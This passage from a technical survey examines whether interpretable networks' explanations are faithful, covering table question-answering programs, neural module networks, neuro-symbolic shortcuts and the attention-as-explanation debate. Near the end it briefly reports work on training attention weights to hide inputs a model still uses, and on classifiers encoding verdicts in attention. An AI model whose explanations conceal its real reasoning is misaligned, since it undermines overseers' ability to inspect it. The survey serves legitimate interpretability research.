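| Japan | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The program prints "Norway" because Norway is in the first row. It never compares the medal counts. The answer to the original question was right only because the table was sorted by rank, with the nation that had the most gold medals at the top. If the small table listed the nations alphabetically, the same program would print "Canada".

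The network would run the same program on the reordered table because its selector's inputs don't depend on row order. Those inputs are the question, the column names, and which columns contain a match for the question. We can therefore predict the error without an experiment.

For this question, the network chose the columns gold, gold, gold and nation. Someone who saw only these choices, as in an attention map, would probably conclude that the network had compared the gold medals and then returned the nation. But `reset`, `previous` and `first` don't use a column, so the three choices of gold had no effect. The clearest benefit of fixing the list in advance is that readers can use the printed operations to correct this kind of misreading.

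The program was also only one operation away from a good one. Dropping the last row makes sense in a medal table, where that row often holds the totals. With `argmax` on gold at step 3, the program would have returned Norway regardless of the order of the nations. The network chose `argmax` at this step when the question was empty. The actual question, which asks for the most, changed its choice to `first`.

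The contributions to the choice of `first` show how this happened.

| Input | Contribution |
|---|---|
| which | −0.21 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| the | −0.09 |
| most | −0.62 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| marker for a match with a column | −0.10 |
| column scores computed from such matches | 1.96 |
| Sum | 0.99 |

The sum of 0.99 means that the probability of `first` rose from almost 0 for the empty question to almost 1. The word "most" correctly counted against `first`, but the word "gold" and the match between the question and a column outweighed it. Neither is a good reason to pick the first row, although both may often have appeared with sorted medal lists in the training tables.

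### Programs chosen without a question

Given an empty question, the network still selects a program for each table. Mudrakarta and colleagues call these table-specific default programs. They list 20 of them, covering 320 tables, and two account for 55% of the tables: `reset`, `reset`, `argmax`, `print` (109 tables) and `reset`, `previous`, `argmax`, `print` (68 tables). For roughly three tables in ten, the default program uses `first` or `last` at the third step, so it picks a row by position even without a question.

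Since the question is empty, the differences between default programs must come from the tables. Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to trace these differences to column names. Names such as "rank", "gold", "silver" and "bronze" favour the program that drops the last row. The network selects this program based on the column names, whether or not the last row contains totals, so it would drop a nation from a medal table that has no total row.

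When the network received the real questions, an average of 36.9% of its operations matched the default program for the table. Mudrakarta and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on the table when choosing operations. The figure is hard to judge without a baseline. All the listed default programs begin with `reset` and nearly all end with `print`, as do many sensible programs, so some matches would occur even if the table had no influence. The medal program matches its default at three of four steps, but the step that differs is the important one.

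A test with a reduced vocabulary supports the same conclusion. Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted all but a few words from every question. The network kept more than half its accuracy with only five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and a marker for a match with a table entry. It still had its column scores, which also contain information about the question.

### Altered tables and altered questions

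The medal program would fail on a reordered table. To see how common such programs are, Mudrakarta and colleagues ran the network, without retraining, on the altered tables that Pasupat and Liang had made to expose spurious programs. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 23%.

They present this as a test of row order, but it is less direct than shuffling the rows. The resampling by Pasupat and Liang also changes which values share a row, and it leaves sorted columns sorted. In a medal table without a total row, the gold column would stay in descending order, and a program that takes the first row would still find the nation with the most gold medals. The altered tables might therefore not expose the shortcut that the medal question illustrates, so the 23% may still include some answers that are right for the wrong reasons. The figure could also make the network look worse than it is, because Pasupat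 and Liang found that the crowd workers' answers ruled out the correct programs for about 9% of the examples they checked.

Row order still affects much more recent systems. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removed questions that depend on the order of a table, then shuffled the rows and columns of the tables for the remaining questions. On WikiTableQuestions, the score of the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 0.47 to 0.33 (on a scale from 0 to 1) after one random shuffle. *MMTU* (2025), a benchmark of table tasks, also found consistent declines in four leading models of its time, and shuffling columns lowered scores more than shuffling rows. These models answer without printing a program, so readers can't see the dependence in an operation such as `first`.

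Mudrakarta and colleagues also altered the questions. They looked for words that often triggered an operation for no good reason. For example, "not" triggers `next`, `last` and `argmin`, and "same" triggers `next`. They built phrases from such words and added them before or after a question without changing its meaning.

| Added phrase | Accuracy when placed before | Accuracy when placed after |
|---|---|---|
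| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| please answer | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| do you know | 31.2% | 29.5% |

The first four phrases together reduced accuracy to 3.3%, where a question counts as correct only if none of the phrases made the answer wrong. The worst single phrase reduced it to 10.0%. The last two phrases, a control made up of words with small contributions, together reduced it only to 27.1%.

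The control matters because integrated gradients could itself be misleading. Here it predicted which harmless phrases would change the answers and which mostly would not, and the results matched those predictions when the phrases were added. This match is much stronger evidence about the network than some contributions looking odd to a person.

Removing words had a smaller effect. Mudrakarta and colleagues deleted words such as "a", "at" and "the" from the questions that the network had answered correctly. Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 28.5%, so the network still answered about 85% of these questions correctly. In "What ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" had triggered `next`, and without it the network chose a different operation and gave a wrong answer. People often leave out such words when they type a search, so this weakness could easily affect ordinary use.

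Better training data may help. A companion note, *It was the training data pruning too!* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018), examines a semantic parser that learns from programs instead of answers. Mudrakarta and colleagues were surprised to find that it rarely produced spurious programs. This was because most spurious programs had already been filtered out of its training data using Pasupat and Liang's altered tables. Without this filtering, the parser's accuracy dropped from 43.3% to 36.3%. Mudrakarta and colleagues suggest adding the altered tables to the training data of networks like Neural Programmer, so that a program that takes the first row would be penalized more often, but they did not test this on Neural Programmer itself.

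### What ran and why it was chosen

The medal program is faithful to what the network did after making its choices, in that every printed operation ran, in the printed order, and produced the answer. But it doesn't show why the network made those choices, and when the answer is right, people can easily supply a reason of their own, such as that the network recognised a table sorted by medals and took a sensible shortcut. The contributions of "gold" and the column match give little support to that explanation.

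Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe the same gap in text classifiers that work in two parts. A selector picks some words from a text, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. We know exactly which words the predictor received, but not why the selector picked them. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The selector could judge the review negative because it contains the word "Iran", then pass on "disappointed". The predictor would also classify the review as negative, and "disappointed" would look like a good reason for that, even though the selector based its decision on "Iran".

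Neural Programmer is safer than these classifiers in one respect. A trained predictor can learn to use the pattern of selected words as a code. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether a separate network could guess a classifier's decisions from the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. For one classifier of news articles, the network guessed correctly 41.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictor used such a code, but its design doesn't prevent this. Neural Programmer's fixed operations cannot learn a code. For example, `first` always takes the first selected row, so only the selector's reasons remain hidden.

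Newer systems keep this division between a learned choice and a fixed operation. In *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024) use a language model to break a question into small steps, each with at most one condition on one column. The model translates each step into SQL, and an ordinary database program runs it. They say this guarantees "100% faithfulness" because the steps produce the answer. The guarantee covers the execution of the steps, not the language model's reasons for planning them, so it would also hold for a plan that answered a question about the most gold medals by taking the first row of the table. They also tested whether the explanations helped people predict the system's answers and catch its mistakes, which is a more demanding standard. A person who reads that plan beside the question has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

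## Do named modules carry out the steps they are named for?

Neural Enquirer's operations are learned and unnamed, while Neural Programmer's are named and mostly have fixed definitions. Neural module networks fall between the two, because their designers name each operation and decide what it takes in and passes on, but training determines what most of the operations do. Researchers can inspect each module's output, such as a set of regions in an image, to check whether its name is accurate.

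### From a question to a chain of modules

*Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for questions about images. A grammatical parser turns each question into a layout that specifies which small networks to connect. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two `attend` modules produce heat maps of the red shapes and the circles. A `re-attend[above]` module shifts the circle map upwards, a `combine` module keeps the overlap, and `measure[is]` turns the overlap into yes or no.

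The modules are trained together on the final answers. Andreas and colleagues wrote that specialisation "arises naturally from the training objective". Reuse gives some reason to expect this. The same `attend[dog]` module helps answer both "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?", so a map that suited only one question would lead to worse answers to the other. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), Hu, Andreas and colleagues were more cautious, naming their modules for their "potential functionality" and noting that nothing in training restricts what a module does.

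*Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text* (Gupta, Lin and colleagues, 2019) adapted the design to passages of text. The network turns "Who kicked the longest field goal in the second quarter?" into `relocate(find-max-num(filter(find())))`, which runs from the inside out. `find` spreads weights over the words of the passage, ideally covering every field goal. `filter` keeps those in the second quarter, `find-max-num` keeps the longest, and `relocate` moves the weight to the kicker.

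Some of these modules contain fixed arithmetic. To find a maximum, `find-max-num` treats the weights on the numbers as probabilities and imagines drawing $n$ numbers from them. With the numbers in increasing order, the probability that $N_j$ is the largest one drawn is

$$p(x \le N_j)^n - p(x \le N_{j-1})^n .$$

If `find` gives equal weight to field goals of 22, 36 and 49 yards and $n$ is 3, the 49-yard goal gets a probability of about 70%. If `find` puts all its weight on the 49-yard goal, that goal gets 100%. Training on answers alone therefore favours a `find` module that already picks out the longest field goal, which is the step `find-max-num` is supposed to carry out.

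### Comparing each module's output with its name

For several years, researchers judged the modules mostly by looking at examples. *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018) went further and tested whether people could understand a network's steps and predict its failures. These tests measure plausibility and usefulness more than faithfulness.

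In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) call a network module-wise faithful if each module has learned its intended operation. They tested this by comparing the modules' outputs with the correct outputs, which annotators marked for every relevant step in 536 examples about images and 215 questions about text. They ran the modules on gold programs, which are correct programs supplied from outside, so that a parser's mistakes would not count against the modules.

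Correct answers supplied by people can be used to test faithfulness here, despite Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against it, because the explanation under test is the program itself. In that program, `find[dogs]` is a claim that a particular step picks out the dogs. If the step's output leaves out a dog, the claim is false. A correct output is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because later modules might ignore it.

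The image task, NLVR2, asks whether a sentence about two images is true. An object detector proposes boxes around possible objects, and each module gives every box a probability. A module selects a box if the probability is above 0.5. The selection is correct if the box and a hand-drawn one share more than half of the area they jointly cover. Precision $P$ is the fraction of selected boxes that are correct, and recall $R$ is the fraction of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. The score combines them:

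$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If an image shows three dogs and a module selects four boxes, two of which correctly mark different dogs, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.67 and its F1 is 0.57. The best possible average F1 is 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

For text, annotators marked the spans of words that each module should select. If $p_j$ is the weight that a module puts on word $j$, its error score is

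$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j \in \text{span } i} p_j ,$$

where $N$ is the number of correct spans. With two touchdowns in a passage, a module that divides its weight equally between them scores 1.39 (using natural logarithms), and one that puts 98% on the longer touchdown and 2% on the other scores 3.93. Weights must sum to 1, so even a perfect module scores $N \log N$, or 5.55 for four spans. The error score is therefore useful for comparing networks on the same questions, but it does not show how far a network is from perfect.

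On the image task, the network with the most flexible `count` module had an accuracy of 71.2%. The underlying image-and-text model, LXMERT, scored 71.7% without modules. But the modular network's F1 for faithfulness was only 0.11, even though it had the correct program for every sentence.

Its average precision and recall were both 0.39. The average F1 can be much lower than both if precision is high in some examples and recall in others. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the examples, precision was 0.07, so about one selected box in fourteen was correct. The scores depend heavily on how they are calculated. The F1 rises to 0.25 without a penalty for boxes that partly overlap a correct one, and to 0.39 when averaged over individual uses of modules. But this network had the lowest overall F1 of the six versions they tested under every method.

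### How one module takes over another's work

One program that Subramanian and colleagues discuss checks the sentence "All the dogs are black" by comparing two counts:

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

Their image shows two dogs, one of which is not black. The network correctly judged the sentence false, but `find[dogs]` missed one of the dogs. They explain that `find` was also doing the work of `filter`. If `find` returned only the black dog, the right answer must have depended on at least one more error in a later module. Had the later modules worked as named, both counts would have been 1 and the network would have judged the sentence true.

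An Annotator in a table executor could also combine steps, but nobody could tell from its row annotations, whereas with `find` a person can look at the boxes and notice that a dog is missing.

Steps also merge when the program has no module for one of them. Without `find-max-num`, for example, a question about the longest touchdown becomes `find[touchdown]`, and `find` alone has to pick the longest. A text network without sorting and comparison modules had an error score of 8.4. Subramanian and colleagues call this a deterioration, which is true only relative to their best text network, which scored 6.5.

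#### An expressive module at the end

The flexible `count` module takes the boxes' visual features as well as their probabilities. It sums the features, weighted by the probabilities, and passes the result through two small networks. It can therefore learn to recognise objects itself, which leaves less need for the earlier modules to do so. In one example, `find` gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, yet `count` correctly returned three.

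A simpler version adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters to adjust, so if the count is too low, training can correct it only by changing the outputs of earlier modules. But it counts overlapping boxes twice and counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. A third version, Graph-count, uses fewer than 300 parameters to discount overlapping and unlikely boxes, and does not take in visual features.

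Executor-5 resembles the flexible `count` module because it could do some of the selecting that earlier executors appear to do in an attention map. A last step that could only read a value from a row already marked as the answer would be more like the simple sum.

Subramanian and colleagues tested an even more direct bypass in the text network, a module called `extract-answer` that predicts the answer without intermediate steps. Removing it from a network trained without correct programs improved the error score from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. The module answered some questions that the named steps could not handle.

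#### Words that carry their context

In the program `filter[red](find[car])`, `find` should attend only to the word "car". But models such as LXMERT and BERT compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "car" may also contain information about "red", and `find` can then select only red cars. In another example, `find[llamas]` selected no llamas. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that it was searching for llamas that were eating, because the sentence contained "eating".

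Neural Enquirer's cell embeddings avoid this problem, but its query embedding does not. For instance, nothing restricts Executor-1 to the words "before the game in Athens".

### Remedies and what they cost

Subramanian and colleagues tried a remedy for each cause. They limited what `count` could do and recomputed the word vectors with the unattended words removed. They also pretrained `find` and `filter` on another dataset, GQA, using labels that showed which boxes were correct.

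| Image network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Simple sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, context removed | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Graph-count, context removed and pretrained | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Combining all three raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47 but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The pretraining itself did not lower it. An F1 of 0.47 is still only about half of the possible 0.89, and not every module improved. The score for `find` rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while the score for `relocate` fell from 0.27 to 0.21. Subramanian and colleagues attribute the low `relocate` scores partly to the module's small targets, such as tongues and spots, which are hard to mark with a box.

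In the text network, adding a training objective for the modules that find numbers and dates, with labels from simple rules, lowered the overall error score from 11.2 to 6.5. The answer score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Like step-by-step training of table executors, this objective rewards some intermediate outputs directly, so those outputs are expected to improve. The error scores for `find` and `filter` also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6 and from 16.9 to 10.7, which is more informative because neither module had labels of its own.

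### Whether faithful modules generalise better

A module that does what its name suggests should work in new programs. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on images with programs of kinds left out of training: longer programs, programs with several filters, and programs with new combinations of modules. The more faithful networks did no better on these programs, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

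The text result was very different. They trained a network on questions that require a maximum or "greater than" and tested it on questions that require a minimum or "less than". The extra labels for intermediate modules raised the answer score on the new questions from 32.3 to 78.3. This makes sense if `find` had been returning only the longest touchdown, leaving `find-min-num` nothing to choose from. But the labels also gave the network more information about numbers and dates, so faithfulness may not explain the whole gain.

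Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models*, got a similar benefit without labelling any module's output. They found that on questions about the longest or shortest field goal, `find` often selected that field goal directly. They then paired questions that share a step, such as "What was the shortest field goal?" and "How many field goals were scored?", and rewarded the network for giving the same `find` output for both.

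Pairing lowered the overall error score from 46.3 to 13.0 and raised the answer score from 70.3 to 73.5. The starting error score is so much higher than the 11.2 in the earlier paper that the two papers' error scores are not comparable. When the network had the correct programs, the answer score rose from 59.7 to 71.5 on questions that combine a filter with a maximum or minimum in ways absent from training. Because pairing supplies no correct outputs, this gain is better evidence that learning the intended steps helps with new programs, although the test set was small.

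A smaller experiment shows how little the answers revealed about `find`. Gupta and colleagues trained networks on only three types of question.

| Pairing used in training | Answer score, maximum and minimum | Answer score, counting | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Maximum and minimum | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Maximum and counting | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

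Without pairing, the network answered most maximum and minimum questions correctly, but its `find` module was of little use for counting. Pairing all three types improved the score on counting questions by more than 22 points and the score on maximum and minimum questions by only about 3. A test with only maximum and minimum questions would have revealed little of this fault.

The third row also shows that consistency alone is not enough. When only maximum and counting questions were paired, the network could satisfy the new objective by always returning the longest field goal. Using all three types together mostly prevented this.

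### Newer systems with assigned roles

In many neuro-symbolic systems, a neural network recognises named concepts, and exact logical rules work out the answer from them. The logical steps are reliable, but the network's concepts may not match their names. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. In its example, a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Training on the decision to stop cannot separate the two concepts, so the network may output "red light" whenever a pedestrian is present. If a later rule lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is present, the car could drive on with people in the road.

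*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these errors to symmetries in the rules. It includes an addition problem in which a network can swap the digits 1 and 2 and still satisfy every constraint. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) report large improvements in learning the right concepts when training also compares each input with a handful of labelled examples.

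Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, measured how often such systems reach right answers through wrong concepts. They compared systems trained on answers with systems that use the same kind of fixed program but get the concepts by prompting a large general-purpose model. Among the questions that only the trained system answered correctly, it had identified the true concepts in none on a test about family relationships, 14% on a test about images of simple objects, and 16% on a test about leaves. In one family question, it reached the right answer by wrongly inferring that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Because the prompted system had failed on all of these questions, the figures probably overstate how often right answers in general rest on wrong concepts.

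An intermediate output can be correct and still carry extra information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) examines networks that predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label. It tests whether the predicted concepts reveal more about the label than the true concepts would. If they do, the network has stored extra information in them, which researchers call leakage. The module-wise F1 would not detect leakage because it treats probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 alike, even though the next module could respond to the difference.

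*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports that networks generally use spare capacity in a concept's representation for such extra information. A row annotation in Neural Enquirer has far more capacity than a filter's yes or no requires. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can drop substantially when a network has to rely on its named concepts alone, much as the text network lost accuracy without `extract-answer`.

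Role changes also occur between language models that work together. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which one agent plans and another carries out the reasoning, with both trained on whether the final answer is right. They blocked attention to one agent's message and measured how much the next message changed. Before training, both agents had a substantial influence. Afterwards, the planner did nearly all the work, and the reasoner often just copied or summarised the plan. Accuracy on a mathematics test barely changed, from 75.0% to 74.4%, so the shift was hard to detect from accuracy alone. Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a training formula that divides the credit for an answer by the number of turns, which favours short exchanges. Blocking attention doesn't require a person to supply the correct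 intermediate output, but it shows only that a message affected the next one, not that the agent who wrote it did its assigned job.

Mixture-of-experts language models send each token to a few of many small networks, called experts, whose roles nobody assigns in advance. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites findings that the choice of expert only weakly matches human subject areas. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) concludes that such a match should not be expected unless training explicitly rewards it.

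Modules trained together sometimes keep their roles. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tested small networks with four separate blocks followed by fully connected layers. Once the blocks were deep enough, each learned one of the task's four functions, up to a scaling factor. This happened even when the later layers, which could in principle have computed all four functions, were deeper than the blocks.

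Another way to preserve a module's role is to avoid training it on the final answer. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes descendants of neural module networks, such as VisProg and ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a program that calls ready-made vision tools. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) uses a vision-language model to recognise concepts and an exact logical circuit to combine them, without training the two together. This system was at least as accurate as vision-language models without the circuit. A ready-made detector can still miss a dog, but training on the final answer hasn't taught it to leave out dogs that a later step would have removed.

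## Do the general tests of attention as explanation apply to table executors?

Researchers can compare the output of each module in a neural module network with the module's name. Neural Enquirer's executors have no names, and field attention is the only part of them that people can easily read. In 2019, researchers disagreed sharply about whether such weights explain a network's output, mostly in networks that classify text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) concluded from three tests that the weights largely do not. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted one of the tests and disputed the other two.

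Both pairs of researchers studied nearly the same network. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text forwards and backwards, produces one vector per word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight and computes the weighted sum, which a final layer turns into a prediction.

### Comparing attention with other measures of importance

If the heavily weighted words are responsible for a prediction, other measures of importance should pick out the same words. Jain and Wallace tested this with two measures, the gradient and leave-one-out. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the ranking by attention weight, using Kendall's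 τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

The average correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 on the binary classification tasks. The table shows the correlations for question answering. The bAbI tasks use short artificial stories.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Leave-one-out, LSTM | Gradient, unmixed encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
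| bAbI 1 (one supporting fact) | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| bAbI 2 (two facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| bAbI 3 (three facts) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that encodes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the trouble. Each of its hidden states can contain information from every word in the text, but an attention map shows each state's weight as if it belonged to one word.

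The contrast between 0.17 and 0.84 is striking, but part of it follows from the arithmetic. In the unmixed network, the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ depends only on the word $\mathbf{x}_t$. For a binary prediction $\hat y = \sigma(\boldsymbol\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t\mathbf{h}_t)$ with fixed weights, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t} = \hat y\,(1-\hat y)\;\alpha_t\left(\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_t}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}\right)^{\!\top}\boldsymbol\theta .$$

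The attention weight $\alpha_t$ is a factor in the gradient, so the two rankings are bound to agree to some extent.

The unmixed network is also much worse at answering questions. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, report that a similar network scored 42.0% on the first bAbI task, where an LSTM scored 99.1%. Their own remedy gives a fairer comparison, because it keeps the LSTM but trains it to make the hidden states in a text less alike. On the second bAbI task, accuracy barely changed (from 40.1% to 40.2%), while the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.16 to 0.70. They used Pearson's correlation because the order of the many words with tiny weights can distort Kendall's τ.

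Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that distortion themselves and warned against treating gradients as the truth about importance. But they pointed out that gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other much better than either agreed with attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing and did not dispute it.

### Shuffled and uniform weights

Jain and Wallace next shuffled the weights of their trained networks 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. They measured change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006. Many other predictions also barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on one word. Predictions of diabetes from the records of patients who had it were an exception, probably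 because a few words are enough to determine the diagnosis.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results mean little if the network never needed attention for the task. They trained new networks with the attention weights frozen at equal values, and some performed almost as well as networks with learned weights. On two sets of news texts, F1 fell by less than a point. They therefore left both datasets out of their later tests.

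A network trained with attention may depend on it even if the network could have learned the task without it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, replaced the attention weights only after training. The table compares the drops in F1 with those of Wiegreffe and Pinter, who used similar but not identical networks.

| Task | Equal weights throughout training | Equal weights after training | Shuffled after training |
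|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences (SST) | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| AG News | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.8 | 9.8 | 14.1 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 2.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Type of anemia | 3.9 | 21.6 | 22.4 |

On 20 Newsgroups, a network could learn the task almost perfectly well without attention, but one trained with attention lost 14 points when its attention weights were shuffled. Dropping the dataset because the task didn't require attention therefore excluded a case where the trained network relied on those weights.

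Mohankumar and colleagues explain why shuffling often matters so little. They measure how closely the hidden states of a text point in the same direction by averaging each state's cosine similarity to the mean state $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$:

$$\mathrm{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \bar{\mathbf{h}}).$$

If two hidden states are (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the sum (1, 0.08), and swapping the weights gives (1, −0.08), which is nearly the same vector. If the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap changes the sum from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9). In ordinary LSTMs, average conicity, a measure of how closely the hidden states align in direction, ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions. After training for diversity lowered conicity, shuffling the attention weights changed the outputs much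 more.

Tutek and Šnajder reach a similar conclusion from the final layer. Because that layer is linear, the network's score for a text is $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i$, where $s_i$ is the score it would give if all the attention were on word $i$. If nearly every $s_i$ is high, rearranging the weights cannot lower the total much. On AG News, a single hidden state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, because the LSTM had spread information about the class across the whole text before attention was applied. When Tutek and Šnajder added a penalty to keep each hidden state close to its own word, this figure fell to 0.615, and shuffling the attention weights lowered performance by 14.6 points instead of 3.9.

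### Different weights, same prediction

In their third test, Jain and Wallace searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 to about 0.69, and often found alternatives near the maximum. In the negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones "was", and the output was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the output.

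Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections. One is that attention weights depend on the rest of the network, because a trained component computes them and it learned alongside the layers that use them. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and chose new weights for each text separately, so they did not produce a network that would attend in this way. They had conceded that the component might be unlikely to produce such weights.

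The other objection is that a second explanation does not make the first one false. This applies especially to binary classifiers, because their output is a single number. The average film review in the data has 179 words, and many different weightings of 179 hidden states can produce the same number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of the network from different random starting points to judge how different the alternative weights were. The copies attended in much the same way on the film review sentences but varied a great deal on records of patients without diabetes, so finding very different weights by deliberate search is less impressive for those records.

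They then trained a whole network as an adversary. Its objective was to match the original network's predictions while attending differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\boldsymbol\alpha_a \,\|\, \boldsymbol\alpha_b).$$

Here $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original, TVD is the total variation distance, KL is another measure of the difference between weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. On all four datasets they kept, they found adversaries with an average divergence above 0.4 and about the same F1 as the original. So networks with different attention weights can make similar predictions. For the same change in output, however, these weights diverged much less than those Jain and Wallace had found separately for each text.

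Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the weights were useful in another model. They took a simple network that processes each word separately and made it combine the words using those weights. The table shows the network's F1.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
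| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset. The adversary's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews, so they were not equally good alternatives. However, the test does not distinguish weights that help a second network by pointing to evidence from weights that help it by encoding the verdict. An LSTM's weights could do either, because it computes them from the whole text. The classifiers of Bai and colleagues show that weights can encode a verdict, since they signalled a review's verdict by attending to meaningless letters.

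Tutek and Šnajder repeated the adversary test but drew few conclusions from it. They argue that an adversary that has to reproduce the original model's mistakes will tend to exploit the same patterns in the data. They also note that we can't tell whether very different weights are deceptive or a legitimate alternative without knowing which explanations are plausible for a text.

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that people can make attention weights deceptive by training models to give little attention to inputs that the models still use.

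The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their results should worry anyone who expects attention to give the one faithful explanation of a prediction. They defended the more modest claim that trained attention weights contain meaningful information about which words matter.

### Erasing the most-attended item

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether attention identifies the important vectors among those it receives, which is a lower standard than identifying the important words. They set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the network changed its decision. Their tasks had five or ten classes, which should make a decision easier to change than in a binary task.

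Their main network attends over the sentences of a document, usually ten or fewer. On questions from Yahoo Answers, erasing the most-attended sentence changed the decision and erasing a random one did not in 8.7% of cases. The reverse happened in 1.3%. The most-attended sentence therefore mattered more often than a random one. But in 89.6% of cases neither erasure changed the decision, perhaps because several sentences each indicated the topic.

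Serrano and Smith then erased items in order of attention until the decision changed. Ranking the items by gradient instead often changed the decision with fewer erasures. In every network with an encoder that mixes words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. Networks without such an encoder needed far fewer erasures, and attention did about as well as gradients or better. Encoding words separately reduced accuracy fairly little here, unlike in question answering, with a loss of three to six percentage points in the networks that attend directly to words.

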